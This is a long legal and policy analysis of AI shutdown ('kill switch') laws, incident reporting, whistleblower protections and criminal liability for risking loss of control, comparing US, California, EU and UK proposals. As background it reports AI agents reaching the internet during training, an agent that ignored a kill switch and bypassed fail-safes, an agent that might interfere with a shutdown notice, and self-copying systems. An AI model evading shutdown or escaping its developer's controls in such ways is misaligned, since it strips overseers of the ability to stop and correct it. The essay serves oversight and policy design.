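A company that reports an incident may be giving the government evidence against itself. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would also be reporting the event that allows the Secretary to restrict its product. The bill makes voluntary disclosure of a violation a factor in setting the penalty but does not guarantee a reduction. SB 53 gives no express credit for disclosure.

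The European Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The American aviation regulator goes further and generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI law could similarly waive penalties for unintentional breaches that a company reports promptly. The waiver should not cover reckless conduct, false reports or claims by people who were harmed, because a company could otherwise use a quick report to escape responsibility for a serious failure.

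The company may also say nothing, in which case the government has to rely on employees. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that SB 53 leaves it entirely to them to report specific catastrophic risks from released models before any harm occurs. The law gives some of them considerable protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

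But these protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident portal, as a recipient.

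Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet and wanted to tell the state. If her job was to train models, she would probably not have been covered. If she worked on safety, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees too, but mainly when they report a violation, and failing to report an incident is a violation only if the company had a duty to report it. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens protection for employees who could have warned the state weeks before the attack. Legislators could fix this by protecting any worker, including a contractor, who reasonably reports that a model has evaded its developer's controls.

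## Who may order a system shut down, and can the developer comply?

An incident report about a dangerous system that is still running is useful only if the developer can shut the system down and an official has the power to order it to. Legislators have often provided for only one of these. Requiring developers to maintain a shutdown capability, which journalists call a kill switch, doesn't help if nobody uses it, and a developer that can no longer control its system cannot obey an order to shut it down.

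DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a company would disable or throttle several technical processes rather than flip a physical switch. This is fairly easy for a model that customers reach over the internet. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* That is good evidence that a developer can turn off an ordinary hosted service, but little evidence that it could turn off a system that resists. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch, bypassed several fail-safes and kept running until people intervened manually. The article gives no date or technical details,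 so it is possible that the kill switch was simply badly built.

### California's retreat

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed a broad shutdown duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the June 2024 version of the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The committee's summary defines this as stopping "any" of three things: the training, the model, and all copies and modified versions the developer controls. "All" would have been a better word than "any", because a developer that could stop only its training runs might have claimed to meet the definition.

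The developer's safety protocol also had to describe the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown, so the company would have made that decision before an emergency. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. This would have helped if the developer refused to act or the system had locked the developer's staff out. The state's Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

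The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, a limit meant to reassure people who download open models. This was sensible, because no developer can turn off a file on a stranger's computer. But each time a copy left the company, the duty covered less of the danger.

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 53 in July 2025, it proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. It stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by answering no. The enacted law does not require even that disclosure. Its ten topics for a safety framework include responding to critical safety incidents but do not mention shutdown, so a company can comply with SB 53 without being able to turn its model off.

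Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include a stop button or something similar so that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But a company that withdraws a model from the market could still run it internally.

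### The Kill Switch Act, step by step

The pending AI Kill Switch Act would create both a duty and a power. Its main sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass the bill before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Under Lieu's July draft for the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to make rules requiring covered companies to maintain four technical abilities:

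- stopping inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions;
- ending users' access to the system;
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a covered incident or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shutting the system down.

The draft does not define the difference between shutting a system down and stopping inference. Shutting down presumably includes the tools and other software around the model, but the text should say so. The list leaves out stopping a training run, which SB 1047 included, and cutting the system's own connection to the internet. Both would have been relevant in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents got online during training. The draft contains nothing about rehearsals, so a company could discover in an emergency that its shutdown command doesn't work. The government would publish voluntary standards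 for shutting systems down, but could publish them as late as three months after the deadline for the binding rules.

In making the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework for responding to evidence of a credible risk of an incident. A company might first limit the system's speed, its users' access or its computing power. It could then disable a particular capability, suspend the system or shut it down, and it could move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The framework concerns the abilities a company must have, but a company that saw a credible risk would still have no express duty to act.

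The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four actions above. The order would have no expiry date, and the draft sets no conditions for restarting the system.

The company would have to preserve the model weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Investigators need the weights to find out why the system misbehaved, but a thief could steal an intact copy or an employee could restart it. The order should therefore require the company to encrypt the copy and keep it offline. An agent that can read the company's email might see a notice before it is shut down and interfere, so the Secretary should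 be able to delay notices where this is a risk.

Homeland Security would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that the servers on a company's list have stopped, but would find it much harder to confirm that the list is complete.

A company that disagreed with the order could petition the Secretary within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition not answered by then would count as refused. A company that petitioned at the last moment might therefore wait seven days after receiving the order to learn that it had lost. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no deadline for that court to rule, although federal courts can generally suspend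 an agency's order while they consider a case.

A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. If the company earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system, the maximum fine is less than the revenue it would lose by obeying, so paying the fine might be cheaper. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. Defying a judge is much more dangerous than paying a fine, but getting a court order would take time.

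Under the draft's 30-day exception for technical defects, a company whose shutdown mechanism fails in an emergency could apparently avoid any penalty by repairing it within a month. The exception would be reasonable for a formatting error in a report, but Congress should make clear that it does not apply to emergency orders.

### "Has occurred" or "is approaching"

The bill allows a shutdown order only after a covered incident "has occurred", and having a dangerous ability is not an incident. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said that the bill addresses the problem of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. But Homeland Security could not have used the bill against either model unless that model had also concealed something or pursued an unintended goal.

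The other example the sponsors used to justify the bill was the break-in at Hugging Face, which it may not cover either. The bill might therefore not authorize an order in either case.

The government can sometimes act before a disaster even under the words "has occurred", because some covered incidents require no harm. For example, an official could act after a system first interfered with a shutdown command. But the official would need to know which company to order. In July, OpenAI had already begun stopping its agents by the time it linked them to the attack, so even an immediate order would only have required what it was already doing.

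Section 29 of the UK superintelligence bill, in ControlAI's campaign draft, would allow earlier action. The Home Secretary could give an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill, such as hacking, "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to the country's security. The direction must also be necessary to prevent or reduce that risk, but the company need not have broken any rule. This power would have fit the case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 much better than the American bill if the models had been British.

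"Approaching" is difficult to apply because it specifies neither a distance nor a speed. Suppose a model passes 40% of a set of hacking tests in January and 55% in June, and experts think the danger begins at 90%. The model is approaching that level, but so is almost every model that improves. A drafter could require evidence that the skill is likely to reach the dangerous level within six months.

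Under section 29, the minister must state the grounds and evidence for a direction, and must consider how severe and imminent the risk is and whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate. A direction can last no more than six months, and the minister can renew it only after a review and a statement to Parliament.

Section 26 makes these safeguards easy to avoid. It lets the minister issue a "suspension notice", which can also stop an activity or the use of a system, if the minister reasonably believes that someone has broken or is likely to break the Act and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for a notice and does not require the minister to consider milder measures or tell Parliament. Since deliberately improving a precursor skill would be an offence, many developers whose models were approaching the dangerous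 level would also be suspected offenders, and the minister could issue a notice instead of using the section 29 power. The simplest fix would be to apply the limits in section 29 to both powers.

The draft provides no express appeal against either measure, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the minister acted lawfully. Anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse could face up to two years in prison. But the draft does not require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, so a company that had lost that ability would have a fairly strong case for a reasonable excuse.

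### Ministers, judges and data centres

According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Alex Sobel's proposed amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. They would have to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before they could resume.

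An order to a data centre's operator can work even if the developer is abroad or has lost control of the system, because the operator can disconnect the machines. It is much less precise than an order to the developer, though, since the same data centre may hold hospital records, a supermarket's payroll and thousands of small businesses' websites.

The amendment could also miss some sites. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says the bill generally covers data centres with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company operates the site only for itself. If the amendment uses the same thresholds, it would not cover a developer's private 9-megawatt site, which could power roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and run many copies of a model. A British minister also could not turn off a data centre in Virginia. ITPro reported the criticism that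 a kill switch solves only half the problem while British firms depend on foreign technology.

The government resisted Lord Clement-Jones's similar amendment, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is true of AI as a whole, but it does not address a proposal to turn off one dangerous system. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If so, the government is seeking wide powers to investigate AI companies while resisting a power to shut down a dangerous system.

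The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress would require a company to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system, so the government could keep the system off without declaring an emergency. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". That capability may be very hard to remove, because an agent that is good at managing a computer network could use the same skills to block a command sent over it. Developers may be able to train the agent not to do this, but it would still have the ability. The summary does not mention emergency orders or a way to challenge the agency.

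Two other proposals give the central role to the Commerce Department. Under the pending FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). A preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a third-party summary, puts the limits at about 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew.

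Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, would let a federal judge in Washington suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

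Under the reported draft, no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule after its experience in June. But the Commerce Department was the one that used the export law then, so barring other departments would not by itself prevent a repeat. The draft would also have to make a judge's order the only way Commerce could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

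| Text | Status | When can someone order a shutdown? | Who decides? | How long can it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | California bill, vetoed in a later version | After harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | A court | As the court orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending US bill | After a covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit |
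| FRONTIER Act | Pending US bill | When catastrophic risk is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | Reportedly about 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | Reported; not introduced | When a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion is imminent | A federal judge | Not reported |
| UK superintelligence bill, section 29 | Campaign draft | When a precursor skill is approaching a dangerous level | Home Secretary | 6 months, renewable |
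| UK data centre amendment | Proposal | When AI poses a catastrophic risk | A minister | At least until the operator reduces the risk |

A judge offers a company better protection than an official does against a government that wants to punish it, and can act within hours if necessary. But most judges know little about AI, and the company will usually have more experts than the government. Congress could let an official issue an order that expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The official could then act in time, and the company would not lose weeks of business before a judge examined the evidence.

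### What would have to stop?

"Shut down" is clear enough when a developer runs the only copy of a model on its own servers, but less clear when, for example, a bank runs a licensed copy in its own building. SB 1047 would not have required the developer to be able to stop the bank's copy unless the developer controlled it. The Kill Switch Act refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might mean the model wherever it runs or only the service that the developer operates. The bank would probably not be a covered entity, because it does not sell access to the model.

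A developer could require customers by contract to stop their copies on request. It could also build in a technical control, such as making each copy obtain a new digital permission every day and stop if it doesn't get one. This would make an emergency shutdown easier, but a failure at the developer could stop every customer's copy at once, and a capable thief might remove the check from a stolen copy.

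The ambiguity matters even more for released weights. If "technology" means the model wherever it runs, a company that publishes its weights can no longer shut the model down, so it cannot comply with the Act. The bill would then effectively ban open-weight releases by covered companies without mentioning them. If the word means only the company's own service, the company could comply by turning off its website while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. Congress should decide openly which meaning it wants. A government can order hosting sites to remove the file, but such an order becomes less useful with every download, so the important decision has to come before release.

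If a system has copied itself, somebody has to find the copies before they can be shut down. An investigator can identify an exact copy from the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a few of the weights changes the fingerprint. A developer that found a copy on another company's server would usually commit a crime by breaking in to delete it. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security give orders only to "the covered entity at issue", and section 29 applies only to someone who develops or operates the system. Neither clearly covers a cloud company that has unknowingly rented a server to an escaped agent. The UK data centre amendment does, which is the best argument for having it alongside the superintelligence bill.

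It would not be enough if the copies were running on ordinary people's computers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has said a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, might help investigators. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions. But people who follow such guidelines are unlikely to host an escaped system.

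Shutdown decisions are hardest when other people depend on the system. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to read 300 scans a day, and its own doctors could read only 100 of them. If a shutdown order lasted 19 days, as the interruption of Anthropic's models did in June, the hospital would have a backlog of 3,800 scans, and some patients might die because of the delay.

The bills address this danger but put the safeguards in the wrong place. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules about technical abilities, but not when issuing an emergency order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but that is different from weighing the harm the shutdown itself would cause. Section 29 requires the British minister to consider how a direction would affect the lawful activities of the company that receives it. It does not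 mention the hospital's activities, though the minister could consider them when assessing proportionality.

Moving the hospital to an earlier version of the model would help if a recent update had caused the problem, but not if both versions had learned the same hidden goal. Hospitals and power companies should therefore keep a fallback that does not depend on the same model, and practise using it. They need one anyway, because an ordinary technical failure can interrupt a service without a government order.

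### Objections to the power

One objection is that the government would abuse the power to order a shutdown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official could probably find a covered incident at any large developer, which makes this worry more serious. The Secretary has to consult two other officials but does not need their agreement. The draft sets no deadline for the report to Congress and does not require that the company receive written reasons.

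These are good arguments for a narrower power, but the government can already stop models, as it did in June. The choice is partly between a power designed for this purpose and other laws that officials can stretch to cover it. A new power would be safer than stretching other laws if it came with written reasons, a short time limit and prompt review by a judge, and if Congress also prevented officials from using those other laws to avoid the safeguards.

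The opposite danger, that officials will not use these powers when they are needed, gets less attention. All the powers are discretionary, so an official who does not believe in the threat need never use them. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. His administration might therefore leave a kill switch unused in the very case that the switch's supporters fear.

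Most alarms are likely to be false because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitoring system detects 95% of emergencies but also gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days there would be about 11 alarms, of which about one would be real. Shutting down a national service each time would be foolish, but slowing it for an hour while staff investigated might be reasonable. This is the strongest argument for graduated measures, and a reason for Congress to require them instead of asking the Secretary to consider them.

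Thierer also doubts that the government could act quickly enough. He is probably right about an attack that takes hours, because officials would first have to learn of it, identify the developer and consult each other. DW adds that the American bill would still rely on private companies to cooperate, and that future models might become able to bypass the switch. The developer's duty is still useful, because the developer is most likely to notice the problem in time. An AI Policy Institute poll cited by Rep. Ted Lieu's office found that 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability, but it does not show what voters think of giving Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown.

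Thierer also worries that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". But Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers that can reliably stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Both effects seem plausible. Customers can reward a better shutdown mechanism only if they can tell which ones work, so the law should require regular tests and publication of at least whether each company passed.

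The Kill Switch Act could also include SB 1047's requirement that developers set shutdown conditions in advance, and add a duty to act when one is met. For example, a company might commit to stopping a run if an agent reached the internet from a closed environment. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop the relevant training run in May as soon as its staff saw what the agents were doing, even without a federal order.

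## When should creating a risk of loss of control be a crime?

Criminal law already punishes people and organisations for creating some risks, even when nobody gets hurt. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction for exposing the public to legionella bacteria from a badly maintained cooling tower. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. This is a useful precedent for making it a crime to risk losing control of an AI system, but scientists already knew how legionella spreads, and inspectors could test the water. Nobody knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, yet the UK superintelligence bill would allow a life sentence for creating it, while the museum faced only a fine.

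### Finding a person to blame

If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers without being told to, no court can convict the agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. Prosecutors must therefore show that a person was at fault earlier. A statute can define that fault by making it a crime to build or release a dangerous system, whatever the system later does, or to omit a required precaution.

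If a law instead punishes people for the harm itself, prosecutors must prove that those people caused it. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a man who handed someone a syringe of heroin had not caused the victim's death, because the victim freely chose to inject himself. A developer might similarly argue that its AI agent's unexpected decision caused the harm. The argument should fail, because the rule in *Kennedy* concerns the free choices of people. A legislature could remove any doubt by stating that an AI system's decision does not, by itself, break the chain of causation.

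### Intentional and reckless development

Section 7 of ControlAI's campaign draft of the UK bill would make it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence, or to engage in activities with "reckless disregard" of the risk of doing so. The prosecution would not have to prove any harm, and each day of a continuing activity would count as an offence.

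The draft would punish carelessness in building a superintelligence, but section 9 would prohibit deploying or operating one only if the person does so intentionally. A bank that bought a superintelligence and switched it on without checking what it could do would probably not be guilty, because courts usually require the accused to know the facts that make their conduct criminal.

Under section 8, a person acts with reckless disregard if there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, and they either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

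English criminal law has generally required more than this since *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and expected the fire to burn itself out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions and held that people are reckless only if they are aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. The decision overruled *R v Caldwell* (1981), under which a person could be reckless about an obvious risk without having thought about it.

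Section 8 largely restores the *Caldwell* approach, although it avoids the unfairness to the two boys by comparing the accused with someone of the same knowledge and expertise. Suppose a researcher improves a model's ability to find tax errors and never considers whether her method could help produce a superintelligence. She is not reckless under *R v G*, but she might be under section 8 if a reasonable researcher would have thought about it.

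There is a good argument for departing from *R v G* here, because its test of awareness makes it easier to convict people who take the danger seriously. A chief executive who wrote that a project had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe was plainly aware of a risk, while a rival who did the same work but sincerely thought the idea was nonsense was not. Companies would soon stop writing such estimates down. Awareness is also hard to establish in a large company, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the July 2026 break-in show.

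English law also has serious crimes that do not require awareness of the risk. Gross negligence manslaughter and causing death by dangerous driving both carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Both require a death and conduct far below a proper standard, whereas section 8 requires no harm and does not use a word such as "gross" or "far". A jury could therefore convict someone for falling slightly below the standard of a reasonable AI researcher, which nobody has had time to establish. A fairer law would require awareness for the offence that carries a life sentence and create a lesser offence, punishable by a fine, for people who should have known of the risk.

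### Two presumptions

The prosecution normally has to prove every element of an offence, a principle affirmed by the House of Lords in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935) and protected by Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Section 8 would help the prosecution with two presumptions. Under section 8(2), a court would presume that there was a substantial risk if the person's activities resulted in, or were "materially connected with", a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking. Under section 8(3), if the person failed to take a precaution prescribed by regulations, and that failure was materially connected with the risk, it would be enough to establish reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".

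The two presumptions are powerful together. Suppose a company forgets to run a required filter on its training data, and its new model is better at hacking. The missed filter alone would lead only to a fine. But if the prosecution proves the missed filter, the improvement and the connection between them, it has apparently proved the reckless form of the section 7 offence unless the defence produces contrary evidence.

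The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions against an accused person, but *Salabiaku v France* (1988) requires states to keep them within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. Section 8(3) probably meets this test, because evidence can rebut its presumption and the trial court must also consider extra precautions, ignored warnings and how foreseeable the risk was. But the trial court cannot count precautions that would only manage a superintelligence once it was built. Even an excellent shutdown mechanism would therefore not help the defence on this point, though the judge could consider it in sentencing.

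Section 8(2), which presumes substantial risk, is harder to defend because it does not mention contrary evidence. Section 8(3) does, so a prosecutor could argue that the drafters meant the presumption in section 8(2) to be conclusive. A defendant could not then rebut it, even with ten expert witnesses who all thought the risk was negligible. British courts would probably let the defendant challenge the presumption, because they must interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention where they can. Parliament should make this explicit by repeating section 8(3)'s words about contrary evidence in section 8(2).

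The presumption also depends on the term "material" improvement, which the draft does not define for this purpose. Section 13 defines it as one that a qualified expert would consider a meaningful increase, but only "for the purposes of this section". Sections 7 and 8 use the same term and refer to section 5, but that section defines precursor skills, not improvements. It is therefore unclear whether a rise in a model's score on a hacking test from 55% to 58% would count. A judge might borrow the definition from section 13, but its limiting words weigh against that, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

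Moving the definition to the general list in section 36 would fix the cross-reference, but "meaningful" would still be vague. For a crime with a life sentence, the definition should refer to a published test and a score.

### Everyone who took part

Section 22 would extend liability to any individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who participates in activities that contribute to it. For example, a technician might replace broken chips in a data centre where a company is secretly running a prohibited project. Her repairs would contribute to the offence, so the law would treat her as having committed it herself. English law normally requires much more to convict an accomplice. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal.

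The technician would have a defence if she could show all three of these things: she did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence, she could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and she took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The third condition is awkward for someone who took no steps because she had no reason to suspect anything, although a sensible court would hold that there were no reasonable steps for her to take. An AI researcher would find the second condition almost impossible to meet, since anybody in the field could reasonably know that better software might contribute to superintelligence.

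The draft does not specify whether a defendant who must "show" these things bears a legal or an evidential burden. A legal burden would require her to prove them on the balance of probabilities, so a jury that thought them equally likely to be true or false would have to convict. Under an evidential burden, she would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

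British courts look at the penalty and at how hard the facts are for each side to prove. In *R v Lambert* (2001), where the defendant said he did not know that his bag contained cocaine, most of the Law Lords thought a legal burden would be disproportionate for an offence punishable by life in prison. But in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted a legal burden for an employer who claimed to have done everything reasonably practicable. The employer had chosen to enter a regulated business, knew the facts best and did not face prison. Section 22 resembles *Lambert* much more than *Davies*. The drafters could copy section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which explicitly creates an evidential burden for several defences.

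People who report a colleague's offence would have less protection than intended. Section 24 requires ministers to create a scheme that gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement. The main offences are in Parts 2 and 3, so the scheme, read literally, could protect an engineer from prosecution for obstructing an inspector but not for reckless development. The Act would also come into force after three months, while ministers would have six months to create this scheme and another for companies and people who report their own accidents.

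### The American recklessness offence

The pending Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress would also punish recklessness. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the offence would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals", who could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. This is narrower than section 22 because it appears to exclude ordinary employees. The Standard reports that some other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, which may be a more useful penalty for a skilled engineer who is likely to try again.

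The word "recklessly" would probably require prosecutors to prove more under the US bill than under the British draft. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court described recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Unless the US bill defines the word differently, a prosecutor would have to prove that an executive was aware of the risk.

It is less clear what the executive must be reckless about. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a superintelligence precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system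 that displays even one.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. In their own press release, the sponsors claim that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". A press release is poor evidence of what a particular model can do, and a defendant could argue that automating "the process" means replacing researchers throughout it, not just helping with some tasks. But the objection is serious, because a prosecutor could quote the sponsors to show what the words were meant to cover. If the prison terms apply to possession, the offence might even cover a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

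Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act sets a higher sentence, at least 25 years, for taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority. But that offence requires the person to take part knowingly, and deciding whether a device is an atomic weapon doesn't require predicting whether it might lead to one.

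### Conduct that would be a crime for a human

California's SB 53, which is law, defines catastrophic risk differently. Its definition, as reproduced in AGORA, covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording lets the legislature use existing criminal law without implying that a model can commit a crime.

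Those crimes are hard to apply to an AI agent because they depend on a state of mind. Suppose an agent told to reduce a hospital's electricity bill turns off the power to a ward, and patients die. If a human had done this, it would be murder if they knew the patients would die, but manslaughter at most if they didn't know anyone was on the ward, and manslaughter is not on the list. Someone therefore has to decide what the imaginary human knew. The fairest method is to assume that the human had the same information as the model, which investigators could take from its instructions and records. It would be simpler to list the results, such as killing a person or taking property without permission, and leave out the state of mind.

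This uncertainty matters little in SB 53 because the definition only affects what developers must plan for and report. The definition also covers cyberattacks regardless of what a human would be guilty of. The comparison with a human would matter more in the CLAIM Act, the discussion draft that would make developers pay damages for AI conduct that would be unlawful for a person. It should not become the basis of a criminal offence, because a court would then punish someone for a hypothetical person's state of mind.

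### Would the wording be too vague?

Under the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay the "current rate" of local wages, because employers could only guess what that was. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people loitering to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each police officer could decide what that meant.

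*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a closer parallel to AI. A federal law increased the sentences of offenders whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court found this test too vague, but it did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

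Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if it is unclear which fact the prosecution must prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. So disagreement among experts about whether a project was dangerous does not make "reckless disregard" unconstitutionally vague. If four experts put the chance that a project would lead to superintelligence at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%, the jury may well have a reasonable doubt and acquit, but it would still know what the prosecution had to prove.

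The definition of the dangerous thing is more vulnerable. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Schlangen. On those figures, AI use alone had raised the rate of progress by more than half. People could agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, because the answer depends on what the law means. Courts accept many laws that depend on matters of degree, so "greatly" might survive. "Could lead to" superintelligence is more likely to be struck down if prosecutors can use it for traits outside the list of six, because a court would have to imagine a chain of future inventions, much as judges had to imagine typical crimes in *Johnson*.

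Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so the new bill would need to define how much human involvement keeps a process from counting as recursive self-improvement.

European law has a similar requirement. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment without law, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets this to mean that people must be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them liable. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that the definition of a medicinal product was too vague for him to know that he could not sell certain items. He lost, partly because the court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. The court would probably be even less receptive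 to this argument from an AI company with a large legal department.

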